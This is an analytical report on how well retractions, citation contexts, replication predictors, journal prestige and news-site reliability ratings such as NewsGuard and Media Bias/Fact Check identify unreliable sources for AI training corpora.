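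Brian Wansink was a food researcher at Cornell University whose work lost credibility after critics found duplicated text and problems with his data. Piccin (2026), in *The retraction ledger of a discredited science lab*, lists 45 of his papers that have a retraction, an expression of concern, a correction or a misconduct flag on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published work. Only 17 of the 45 are retracted, so a filter that removes only retracted papers would keep the other 28. Together the 45 papers have 3,025 citations, 739 of which came after the first public warning about the cited paper.

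In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal reported that they had asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It recommended a Wansink paper as the most directly relevant study and didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Of that paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction. When they asked about an immune-system protein called TIGIT, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but the Wansink case shows that a chatbot's answer can still omit a retraction nine years after it was issued.

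The small amount of evidence suggests that later citations often don't mention the problem. Gracia confirmed 24 late citations to retracted papers. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the results. He treats these as individual cases because his check of the citations fell short of the standard he had set. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a study of one researcher's clinical trials, which found that notices had little or no effect on how often others cited the trials.

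### Whether models know about retractions

If models learned during pretraining which papers had been retracted, they could discount those papers without any filtering. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models on 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The papers had received a lot of attention on social media, so their retractions were the most likely to appear in the training data. The models' training data extended at least nine months past the last retraction. For each paper, Thelwall gave the models only the title and abstract, with no web access, and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

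| Model | Recognised as retracted | Wrongly called not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 88% |

All three models recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guessing at these rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 papers, so the correct answers were not just lucky guesses. But the models' explanations were often wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the journal's notice was about the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

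Many of the wrong answers said that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, so the models may have searched the text provided instead of recalling what they had learned. A different question might have produced better results. The test also doesn't show whether the models treat the retracted findings as true.

Thelwall then gave the models 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. The models produced 55 false alarms when given the full text and 28 when given only titles and abstracts. About half of the full-text answers were missing or in the wrong format, so the 55 false alarms came from about 49,000 usable answers, a rate of 0.11%.

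Even this low rate is too high for filtering, because retractions are rare. Suppose 200 papers out of 100,000 have been retracted. At the average rates for titles and abstracts, a model would correctly flag about 30 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 57 of the others, so two-thirds of its flags would be mistaken. It would probably do worse with obscure papers. Looking papers up in the Retraction Watch database takes less compute and is far more reliable.

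These models also could not replace editors in deciding which papers deserve retraction. When Thelwall prompted them to identify clear errors in the ordinary articles, their outputs listed supposed errors in 58% to almost 100% of articles, depending on the journal and the model.

### Precision, recall and delay

Two measures describe how well retractions identify flawed papers:

precision = retracted papers that are flawed / all retracted papers

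recall = flawed papers that are retracted / all flawed papers

Retraction has high precision as a sign that a paper is flawed if "flawed" includes any serious problem with the research or its publication. Journals rarely reverse a retraction. The September database has one reinstatement for every 417 retractions, and some of those reinstatements are new versions rather than reversals. Precision is lower if "flawed" means that the claims are false, because the claims in papers retracted for plagiarism or duplication may still be true.

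Recall is much worse. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) quotes an estimate by Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, that journals now retract about 2 papers per 1,000 each year. He calls this a measure of "cleanup", not of how many bad papers remain. Suppose, then, that a corpus has 100,000 papers, that journals have retracted 200 of them (0.2%), and that 5,000 (5%) are seriously flawed. The 5% is only an assumption. Even if every retracted paper is flawed,

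recall = 200 / 5,000 = 4%

Removing all 200 retracted papers lowers the flawed share of the remaining papers from 5% to 4.8%. The absence of a retraction is therefore almost no evidence that a paper is sound. If only 2% of papers were seriously flawed, retractions could catch up to 10% of the flawed ones, but would still miss most of them. However, these figures count every paper equally. Prominent papers probably receive more scrutiny, so retractions may catch a larger share of the flawed papers that other texts repeat.

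Retractions also come late. Oppenlaender's figures for seven of the ten publishers show how much the delay varies, along with the rate:

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median delay after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 320 | 480 days |
| IOS Press | 284 | 651 days |
| PLoS | 27 | 1,568 days |
| IEEE | 18 | 41 days |
| Wiley | 6 | 940 days |
| ACM | 6 | 189 days |
| Elsevier | 4 | 558 days |

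For most of these publishers, a corpus builder who checks papers a year after publication will miss more than half of the eventual retractions. The true delays are probably longer, because the medians leave out flawed papers that nobody has retracted yet. A retraction issued after a model has finished pretraining cannot change the corpus it was trained on.

### What retraction rates measure

A single investigation can dominate a publisher's retraction record, so Hindawi's rate, which is 80 times Elsevier's, does not show that its papers were 80 times as likely to be flawed. Hindawi's retractions surged in 2022 and 2023, around the time that Wiley bought the company and investigated paper mills that had exploited its journals. ACM, a computing society, issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*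 (2026) reports that one Taylor & Francis journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026.

IEEE and ACM also have different policies. IEEE announced in 2019 that it would look for problems proactively. ACM calls its retraction threshold "extremely high" and moves papers it removes entirely to an archive closed to the public. ACM's record contains no retractions for plagiarism, although it publishes in much the same fields as IEEE. Oppenlaender thinks the high threshold is a more likely explanation than unusually honest authors. That seems right, though his data can't rule out other explanations.

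Publishers can also retract papers only for what they can prove. In Sokolov's collection of nearly 15,000 computing retractions, fewer than 2% involved direct misconduct over authorship. Yet journalists at an Estonian science site secured co-authorship of a finished paper for $800 in 20 days. Such sales happen in private messages and leave no trace in the paper.

Comparisons between countries need the same caution. Authors based in China were involved in about 65% of the retractions in Oppenlaender's data but only 16.5% of the publications. He links this to pressure to publish and to paper mills. Both are real problems, but publishers that search for paper mills will also retract more papers from the countries where the mills do most of their business. Excluding IOS Press, where the publication counts make the ratio meaningless, the overrepresentation ranges from 1.9 times at Elsevier to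 6.8 times at SAGE. A fixed difference in the quality of Chinese research wouldn't easily explain such a wide range.

Baas (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, similarly attributes differences between countries and fields to research practices, scrutiny and how easily journals retract. Two-thirds of Senegal's most-cited scientists had at least one retraction, but that figure is probably based on a handful of people. A filter that removes individual retracted papers makes limited use of these uneven records. Scoring every other paper by its country's or publisher's retraction rate would penalise authors for how closely others had examined their colleagues' work.

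## Citation context and journal reputation

Retraction records miss most flawed papers, but researchers often find problems that no journal has acted on, and some describe them when they cite the paper. A citation count is a popularity signal because it rises by one whether the citing author relied on the result, failed to reproduce it or listed it among ten related studies. The sentence containing the citation can be a credibility signal because it sometimes includes a judgement from someone who tested or examined the claim.

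### From citing sentence to score

The best-known system for classifying citations is scite, a commercial index. Its developers, Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021), reported that it had processed over 25 million full-text articles and classified more than 880 million citation statements.

The software finds each citation in an article's full text, matches it to the reference list to identify the cited paper, and extracts the sentence along with its neighbours. A trained model then labels the citation as supporting the cited work, disputing it (scite's word is "contrasting") or merely mentioning it. The last step is to add up the labels for each cited paper. One simple score is

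support share = supporting citations / (supporting citations + disputing citations)

Suppose two papers have 200 citations each:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning | 185 | 185 |
| Supporting | 14 | 3 |
| Disputing | 1 | 12 |
| Citation count | 200 | 200 |
| Support share | 93% | 20% |

A corpus builder who weighted papers by citation count would treat these two alike, while the support share separates them clearly. But the support share uses only 15 of each paper's 200 citations, and most papers have far fewer it can use. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, quote averages from scite's developers: 92.6% of citation statements merely mention the cited work, 6.5% support it and 0.8% dispute it. At those rates, about 85% of papers with 20 citations would have no disputing citation, and a single supporting one would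 give them a perfect score. Adding one imaginary supporting citation and one imaginary disputing citation to each paper's count lowers scores based on few citations the most. A paper with one supporting citation falls from 100% to 67%, while Paper A falls only from 93% to 88%.

### How accurate the labels are

Bakker and colleagues, who are librarians, checked scite on systematic reviews that cited retracted pharmacy papers. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, so its authors should be unusually careful readers. Of 313 citations to papers in scite's database, 97 were missing from the index and 118 had no label because scite lacked the full text. That left 98:

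| Label | scite | Librarians |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Disputing | 0 | 17 |

Both of scite's supporting labels were right, but it missed the other 40 supporting citations and all 17 disputing ones. At similar error rates, scite would show about one supporting citation for Paper A and none for Paper B, so the difference between them would disappear.

The comparison is a little unfair to scite. The librarians counted a citation as supporting if the review included the retracted study in its results without criticism, but a model can't detect support in a sentence that merely lists the included trials. The sample is also small, several years old and limited to retracted papers, though these are the papers for which a corpus builder would most want disputes to show up.

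Newer classifiers do reasonably well on standard tests. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, compared small models trained on labelled citations with eight open language models that received only instructions and a few examples. They used macro-F1, which calculates the following score for each class and averages the results, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one:

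F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained models scored 0.85 on a test with three classes and 0.70 on one with six, compared with 0.76 and 0.62 for the best prompted models. The prompted models had 8 to 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Neither test had a class for disputes. The three classes were background, method and result, and the closest of the six was "comparison or contrast", so the scores are weak evidence of how well software finds disputes.

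All eight models in the study did worse without the citing sentence, and with only the authors' names they scored between 0.09 and 0.35. A corpus that stores only abstracts therefore can't supply this signal. Models that reasoned before answering were no more accurate and took 22 to 653 times as long per citation, which would matter when labelling hundreds of millions of citations.

The share of citations that count as disputes depends heavily on the definition. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 19% of the citations in 1,746 language-processing papers as contrasting, compared with scite's average of 0.8%. Part of the gap probably comes from their broader definition, which includes citations of any competing method that the new paper improves on. A surpassed method may still have worked exactly as reported, so a corpus builder would need a narrower class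 for citations that challenge a claim's accuracy.

### How rarely citing authors pass on a warning

Even a perfect classifier can find only the warnings that authors write down. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate in 2015. Less than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication attempt. That figure includes successful replications, which authors have less reason to mention, so the share for failures alone may be higher. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, for example, found that 12% of the later citations they read acknowledged the failure to replicate.

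Failed replications reduced citations by only 5 to 9% relative to successful ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even the 14% decline that Clark and colleagues estimated would be hard to notice in a citation count.

The wording of citations also changes only slightly. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* examined four psychology findings that large, multi-laboratory replications had contradicted. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that positive citations fell slightly afterward and negative ones rose slightly, while most authors ignored the new result. Only half of the papers that acknowledged the challenge gave arguments or evidence for the original finding.

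Retractions are more visible than failed replications, but authors seldom mention them either. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) studied citations to retracted papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) reports their finding that only 5.4% of the citation contexts written after the retraction mentioned it. Of the later citations to one fraudulent clinical trial that researchers analysed, 96% did not mention the retraction.

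This makes averaging a poor way to combine citations. If a retracted paper has 20 later citations, each with a 5.4% chance of mentioning the retraction, the chance of at least one warning is

1 − (1 − 0.054)²⁰ = 67%

On average, though, only about one of the 20 would contain a warning, and a few routine supporting citations would outweigh it. Software that flagged a paper for a single warning would catch more of these papers, but it would also wrongly flag more sound papers that are popular. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of ordinary citations as disputes, a sound paper with 20 citations has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a sound paper with 200 has an 87% chance. The software could instead pass each possible warning to a person or a stronger model to read in full. For retractions, a builder can check the Retraction Watch database, so citation context is most useful for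 problems that never led to a formal notice.

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation (2025)* measured how closely citing sentences matched the claims in the papers they cited, and found that the match worsened as the cited paper's citation count rose, possibly because authors cite famous papers to show familiarity with a field rather than to use their content. A supporting citation may therefore support a claim that the original paper never made.

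Language models could make written disagreement rarer still. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from their 1,746 papers and asked six models to fill the gaps, given the sentences on either side and details such as the paper's title and section. Of the models' sentences, 10.7 to 17.2% were contrasting, compared with 19% of the human authors' sentences. The models replaced 12.5 to 31.1% of the original contrasting sentences with supporting ones. They also cited papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people had chosen.

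The test probably overstates the effect on real papers, because the models had no access to the authors' findings. A researcher who asks a model for help with a draft would normally tell it about a conflicting result.

### Papers that cite retracted work

Software could also ignore the wording and look only at which papers an article cites. An article that cites retracted work may share its problems, particularly if both came from the same paper mill. The Feet of Clay Detector already flags such articles for reassessment.

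Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well these links predict future retractions. He took 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 and counted how many of each paper's references had been retracted by the end of January 2024. He fixed these scores before looking at the outcomes, then checked which of the 10.5 million papers had been retracted between February 2024 and October 2026. Those later retractions were already on record when he ran the test, but the scores did not use them.

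| Retracted papers cited | Papers | Later retractions | Rate | Rate without reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,277,289 | 3,640 | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 187,735 | 502 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 23,200 | 119 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3–4 | 6,175 | 51 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 1,451 | 11 | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Papers that cited retracted work were 8.8 times as likely to be retracted as papers that did not. Part of this difference arises because journals often retract papers in batches, and papers in the same journal tend to cite one another. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were 2.99 times as high for those that cited retracted work. The length of the reference list did not explain the remaining difference.

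Even a threefold increase leaves the risk of later retraction very small. Journals later retracted only 9 of the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work, and 84% of all later retractions were of papers that cited none. Removing every paper that cites retracted work would discard 218,561 papers to catch 683 later retractions, or about one in 320. It would also remove many useful reviews and critiques, including some that warn readers about the retracted papers. Reviews made up 70% of the papers with five or more citations to retracted work, and journals almost never retracted those reviews.

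The journal's retraction rate was even less useful in the main test, where only one of the 1,000 papers ranked riskiest by this measure was later retracted. But when Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, the share later retracted rose to 6.8%, compared with 1.1% for citations to retracted work. A journal's retraction rate may therefore help during an investigation but become nearly useless soon afterwards.

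All of these figures understate how many of the flagged papers are flawed, because the study covered less than three years of later retractions and many bad papers are never retracted. The figures fairly measure how well flagging predicts retraction, but a corpus builder needs to know which findings are sound.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

The largest test of whether anything predicts sound findings is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It aimed to find out whether researchers could create automated indicators of credibility, as Brian Nosek, one of its leaders, explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* (2026). The programme sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

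In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate claims from 164 of these papers. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the original. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant result with the same pattern. The effects were also much smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the originals. Twelve other definitions of success gave rates between 28.6% and 74.8%, so how accurate any predictor appears depends partly on which definition a researcher uses.

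People predicted fairly well which papers would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports accuracy of 76% for structured group discussions and 78% for prediction markets, in which participants bet on the results. Since about half of the papers replicated, guessing would be right about half the time. Both figures come from each method's best-performing measure, so they are somewhat flattering. Assembling a group to discuss every paper in a corpus of millions would also be impractical.

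None of the three automated methods was consistently effective. This casts doubt on earlier reports that machines could predict replication, but it isn't strong evidence about current language models, because the programme began in 2019.

Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found a median correlation of 0.23 between replicability and the human and machine predictions. Simpler indicators of credibility did even worse. Their median correlation with measures of whether a finding holds up was only 0.08, ignoring whether correlations were positive or negative, which means that one measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. The strongest correlation was 0.55, so some indicators may be worth pursuing, but the programme found no simple indicator that was reliable in general.

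Shared data and code look more promising, at least for checking calculations. When SCORE researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data, they got approximately the same result for 91% of the papers that shared both data and code, but for only 38% of those whose data they had to rebuild from public sources. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research (2026)* similarly estimated that the probability of reproducing a finance result was 45 percentage points higher when the authors' materials were available, after adjusting for other characteristics of the claim.

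Some of this advantage comes from shared materials making the original steps easier to follow. A reproducible calculation can still lead to a conclusion that fails in new data. In SCORE, economics had the lowest estimated replication rate of any discipline (43%) but one of the highest reproduction rates (70%). Education had the highest replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%). These estimates are very uncertain, but they are a good reason not to treat shared code as proof that a finding is true.

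### Journal prestige

A corpus builder could more easily score each journal once and apply that score to all its papers. The usual measure of a journal's prestige is its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. The impact factor is therefore a popularity signal, though universities often use it as evidence of quality.

*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) tested both measures in psychology and neuroscience. It used 667,208 statistical tests from 45,144 articles, recalculated by software, and the results of 190 replication attempts.

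| Measure of quality | In higher-impact journals | In more-cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that change whether a result is significant | Fewer: from about 4 per 100 tests to just under 2 | No clear difference after adjustment |
| Strength of the statistical evidence | Slightly weaker | Almost no difference |
| Replication | No better, and possibly worse | No clear difference |

The lower error rate is the best evidence in favour of prestige. Editors and reviewers at these journals may catch more mistakes, or authors may check their work more carefully before submitting there. But almost all of the improvement occurred between impact factors of 0 and 2, and the statistical model explained only about 2% of the variation in errors. Impact factor is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an individual paper.

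The evidence on replication is harder to interpret. In the full analysis, papers in higher-impact journals replicated less often, but a separate test of whether the relationship existed was inconclusive. Dougherty and Horne also cite two earlier studies that found a correlation of about −0.42 between impact factor and statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. But a lower replication rate doesn't necessarily mean lower standards, because prestigious journals favour surprising claims, which are more likely to be wrong even when reviewers are equally careful.

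These results also come mostly from established journals in one group of fields. Respected journals may still be better than those that will publish anything for a fee, so excluding journals with little or no real peer review could improve a corpus. Giving extra weight to the most prestigious established journals is much harder to justify, because it would mostly favor papers for appearing in highly cited journals, with little evidence that their findings are more likely to be true.

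## Reliability ratings of websites and news outlets

Several organisations give each news outlet a single rating that applies to everything it publishes, much as an impact factor does for a journal. A corpus builder can apply these ratings easily, because web pages in a corpus usually come with an address that identifies the site. The ratings are more direct evidence of accuracy than links or votes, but they cover a tiny part of the web, and one of the main raters is at the centre of a political and legal dispute in the United States.

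### How raters score a site

NewsGuard, a New York company founded by two media veterans in 2018, employs journalists to score news sources from 0 to 100. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the process. An analyst judges a site against nine criteria, each worth a set number of points. The criteria include whether the site repeatedly publishes provably false information, corrects errors, cites multiple sources and viewpoints, and discloses its owners and funding. Senior staff check the score, and the publisher can comment before it appears. The company has rated 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites.

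NewsGuard's score reflects transparency as well as credibility, so it doesn't measure the proportion of a site's articles that are true. A site loses points for hiding its owners even if its reporting is accurate, and it can gain points by disclosing them without changing its reporting. NewsGuard counts more than 2,000 sites that improved their practices after dealing with its analysts, but that total includes improvements in transparency as well as credibility.

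Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose ratings Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used in their study of crawler blocking, gives labels instead of points. It rates a site's factual reporting from very low to very high, its politics from left to right, and its overall credibility as low, medium or high. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) says the credibility rating combines factual accuracy and bias with traffic and longevity, so it is partly a popularity signal.

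Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "perennial sources", meaning sources whose reliability they have discussed. Each entry records how the discussion came out: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, collected 553 sites from this list and 4,138 from MBFC, and sorted both into three groups:

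| | Reliable | Mixed or no consensus | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| Wikipedia | 28% | 18% | 54% |

The difference probably has more to do with how sites get onto each list than with how strict the raters are, since editors have little reason to discuss a source that nobody objects to.

Open datasets merge existing lists. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, combined two of them into a set of 2,672 sites, each with a score from 0 to 1:

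score = 0.50 × category + 0.15 × Iffy.news score + 0.15 × fact checks + 0.05 × popularity + 0.05 × age

The category score ranges from 0 for fabricated news to 1 for reliable sites. Iffy.news is one of the two lists used. Popularity is measured by traffic rank, and age is capped at 20 years. If a signal is missing, its weight is added to the category's.

Some parts of this formula are hard to defend. It gives credit for age, although Loth and colleagues found that the median site on their list was 14 years old and concluded that age was not a strong signal of misinformation. As they describe it, the formula also rewards a fabricated-news site for having one claim fact-checked. If the site has no fact checks, the weight of the fact-check component goes to the category score, which is 0 for fabricated news. If it has one, the fact-check component is 0.82, which adds 0.12 to the site's score.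 This affects few sites, since only 67 have any fact checks.

CRED-1 is effectively a blocklist, since only eight of its sites count as reliable. Loth and colleagues warn that a site's absence from the list means nothing is known about it. Merging its sources adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because Iffy.news, which supplies 76% of the sites, takes its ratings from MBFC.

### How far raters agree

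The best evidence for these ratings is that different raters reach similar conclusions. Lin and colleagues compared rating sets in 2023 and found a 0.81 correlation between MBFC and NewsGuard, according to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026). Lin and colleagues also merged six databases into one score for each of 11,520 news sites. Other researchers now use these scores as a standard reference.

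A correlation of 0.81 means that one rater's scores account for about two-thirds of the variation in the other's. That is high enough to separate the best sites from the worst, but raters can still disagree widely about individual outlets. Agreement also doesn't prove the ratings are right. The raters apply similar journalistic standards and probably read many of the same fact checks, so they could make the same mistakes.

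### Scoring unrated sites from links and shares

Burdisso and colleagues tried to extend ratings to new sites by following links. They took 103 million articles from Common Crawl's news collection and mapped the links among about 17,000 English-language news sites. Each site known to be reliable starts with a rating of 1, each unreliable one with −1, and the rest with 0. One of their two best methods then computes

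reliability of v = rating of v + γ × sum, over every site u that links to v, of (share of u's links that go to v) × reliability of u

The constant γ sets how far reliability spreads through the network. Values below 0.5 worked best, so a site's close neighbours matter most.

This is almost the formula for PageRank, except that only rated sites start with credit, and that credit can be negative. As with PageRank, the reason for a link does not affect the score. Suppose γ is 0.4, and an unrated newspaper receives 10% of the links from a site with a reliability of 1 and 30% of the links from a site with a reliability of −1. Its score is 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.08, so the method classifies it as unreliable, even if the second site links to it only to attack its reporting.

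To test the method, the researchers hid the ratings of a fifth of the sites at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were right for 82% of 2,117 sites, only a modest improvement over the 77% that would have been right if every site had been called reliable.

The paper's summary highlights a rank correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's scores, but in that test the method already had labels for the sites it was scoring. Without them, the correlation was about 0.67. PageRank alone, which uses no ratings, reached 0.54.

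The PageRank result suggests that well-linked news sites tend to be more reliable than poorly linked ones, which would put k below 1 in the earlier selection formula. However, the comparison used at most 85 sites, and well-known outlets may score well partly because they can afford things like a formal corrections process.

Reliability inferred from links is a poor check on popularity, since both come from the same map of links. A careful site that nobody links to gets a score of 0, which the method's classification rule treats as unreliable. Burdisso and colleagues suggest treating such sites as unknown instead. Only about 40% of the sites with ratings appeared on their map.

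Sharing patterns have the same weakness. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* used 24,658 English-language Telegram chats and connected two news sites if they appeared in the same chats more often than expected by chance. Sites of similar reliability tended to appear together, but only modestly (0.22 on a correlation-like measure). The researchers then trained models to classify sites as unreliable, questionable or reliable.

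| Method | Accuracy with article text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the network | 63% | 53% |
| Model without the network | 55% | 47% |
| Always guessing the most common class | 45% | 45% |

The network improved the predictions in both cases. But without the text, the best model identified only 42 of the 171 unreliable sites in the test, and averaging the scores of a site's neighbours was right only 38% of the time. The paper's aim was to show that networks help, not to build the best classifier, so better versions may exist. At this accuracy, a corpus builder who removed sites based on the predictions would lose many good ones.

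### One score for a whole site

A site's rating is a weak guide to any one of its articles. Suppose a low-rated site has published 1,000 articles, of which 200 make false claims. Removing the site from the training data also removes the other 800, perhaps including the only local coverage of some event. The Telegram study left out social media and video platforms because their content varies so much, but Eldifrawi and colleagues used data that include MBFC ratings for Medium and Facebook.

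Ratings also change over time, which matters more for training than for browsing because a corpus can contain articles from more than a decade of crawls. A builder who applies today's rating to a 2014 article is judging it by the outlet's later behaviour. A strict cutoff makes this problem worse, since a small change in score can remove a site's whole archive. NewsGuard keeps a history of each site's ratings, so a builder could in principle match each article to the outlet's rating at the time, at least back to 2018.

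A larger limitation is that the ratings cover few sites. Ostendorff's study of crawling included 5.7 million sites. Even if all 12,765 websites that NewsGuard has rated were among them, they would make up about 0.2%. Rated sites probably supply more than 0.2% of the text, but most medical sites, company pages, forums and personal blogs have no rating. Treating unrated sites as neutral will therefore change little outside the news, while treating them as unreliable will exclude most of the web.

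Ratings are also scarce for sites in languages other than English. Most sites in CRED-1 publish in English. Burdisso and colleagues built link maps for many languages but tested only the English one, because most available ratings were for English-language sites, and the Telegram researchers excluded other languages for a similar reason. Researchers could run these methods in Swahili or Vietnamese, but they would have few ratings to start from or to test the results against.

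### Ratings built from articles

Eldifrawi and colleagues tried to solve some of these problems by judging a site from its articles. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, with equal numbers of sites that MBFC rated low, medium and high in credibility. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each article without being told which site it came from. It judged whether the article was factual (using Google search results as evidence), politically biased or propagandistic, and whether its title was deceptive. Newer articles counted for more:

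weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

A simple decision tree then predicted the site's MBFC rating from the weighted results. It was right 88.4% of the time, or 83.4% when the articles' dates were ignored. GPT-5.5 was right 58.9% of the time when it judged up to five articles from each site. The method also reached 92% accuracy on 60 sites whose articles were all newer than Llama 3.3, so it doesn't depend on the model having seen the articles in training.

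The tree relied mostly on the share of articles that were factual and the share that were free of propaganda. A rank based on incoming links contributed less than half a percent, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a credibility signal that doesn't reward popularity.

The errors came from sites with few articles. The site act.tv had only five, one from 2025 and four from 2016, so the newest article carried 71% of the weight. When the model misjudged that article, the site's predicted rating rose from medium to high. The only Fox News article in the sample was accurate and neutral, so the tree predicted high credibility for an outlet that MBFC rates low. There were no errors among sites with at least eight articles.

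The weighting suits a reader deciding whether to trust a site today, but it suits a corpus less well because a site's recent improvement doesn't make its old articles more accurate. A builder who could judge every article would have little need for the site's score and could keep or remove each article individually. But running a large model and a web search for every page in a full corpus would be very expensive, so judging a sample from each site is a reasonable compromise.

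### Models that imitate the raters

An accuracy of 88% here means that the method agreed with MBFC 88% of the time, but it doesn't show how often the ratings are correct. Most research of this kind relies on the same few raters. MBFC supplied all the site ratings in the study by Eldifrawi and colleagues, 78% of those collected by Burdisso and colleagues, and most of CRED-1. If MBFC is too harsh on some kind of outlet, a model that learns from its ratings will probably be too harsh as well, and its harsh ratings will be counted as correct when it is tested against more MBFC ratings.

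Asking a language model to judge reliability doesn't solve the problem. Loru and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B whether 2,302 news sites were reliable, based on the text of their homepages. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rated a third of those unreliable. All three made this mistake considerably more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones. The homepage words they picked out as signs of unreliability included both "Trump" and "Biden", so their ratings may partly reflect political subject matter.

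These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Eldifrawi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yang and Menczer in which nine models rated sites from their names alone. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with those of human experts. The models seem to share many of the same errors, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that a site deserves its rating.

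### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers who want to avoid appearing on disreputable sites, so a low score can cost a publisher money. Since 2022, Newsmax, a conservative network with low scores, has accused the company of bias against conservative media. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in December 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets.

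*A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), a critical article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, reports that NewsGuard rates *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, as more than twice as reliable as Newsmax. It also notes that Steven Brill, one of NewsGuard's founders, suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax".

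NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published criteria to everyone. It points out that the conservative outlets Fox News, the *Washington Examiner* and the *Daily Caller* score higher than MSNBC, the *Daily Beast* and *Daily Kos*, respectively. Newsmax also scores lower than conservative competitors for advertising, including Fox News and *National Review*. Complaints have come from the left too. *Consortium News*, a left-leaning site with low ratings, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023, and a court dismissed the case in 2025, holding that the ratings were protected opinion.

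NewsGuard's examples are good evidence against the claim that conservative outlets always score lower, but neither side's examples settle whether the ratings are biased on average. Settling that would require comparing equally accurate outlets with different politics. The *China Daily* example raises a different problem. Even if the ratings are politically neutral, a total score across nine criteria can hide what a corpus builder most needs to know. A state newspaper could earn points for naming its owner and correcting errors while leaving out whatever its government dislikes. A builder worried about propaganda would do better to use the results for individual criteria, along with a separate label for state control.

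Andrew Ferguson explains in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to use lists of "unsafe" publishers to coordinate boycotts. The agency's legal case therefore doesn't depend on whether the ratings are fair. In May 2025 it demanded extensive records from NewsGuard, one of at least 17 organisations to receive such a demand. NewsGuard handed over about 41,000 pages, but argued that the FTC was punishing it for protected speech and that its share of the market for such advertising tools was below 0.1%.

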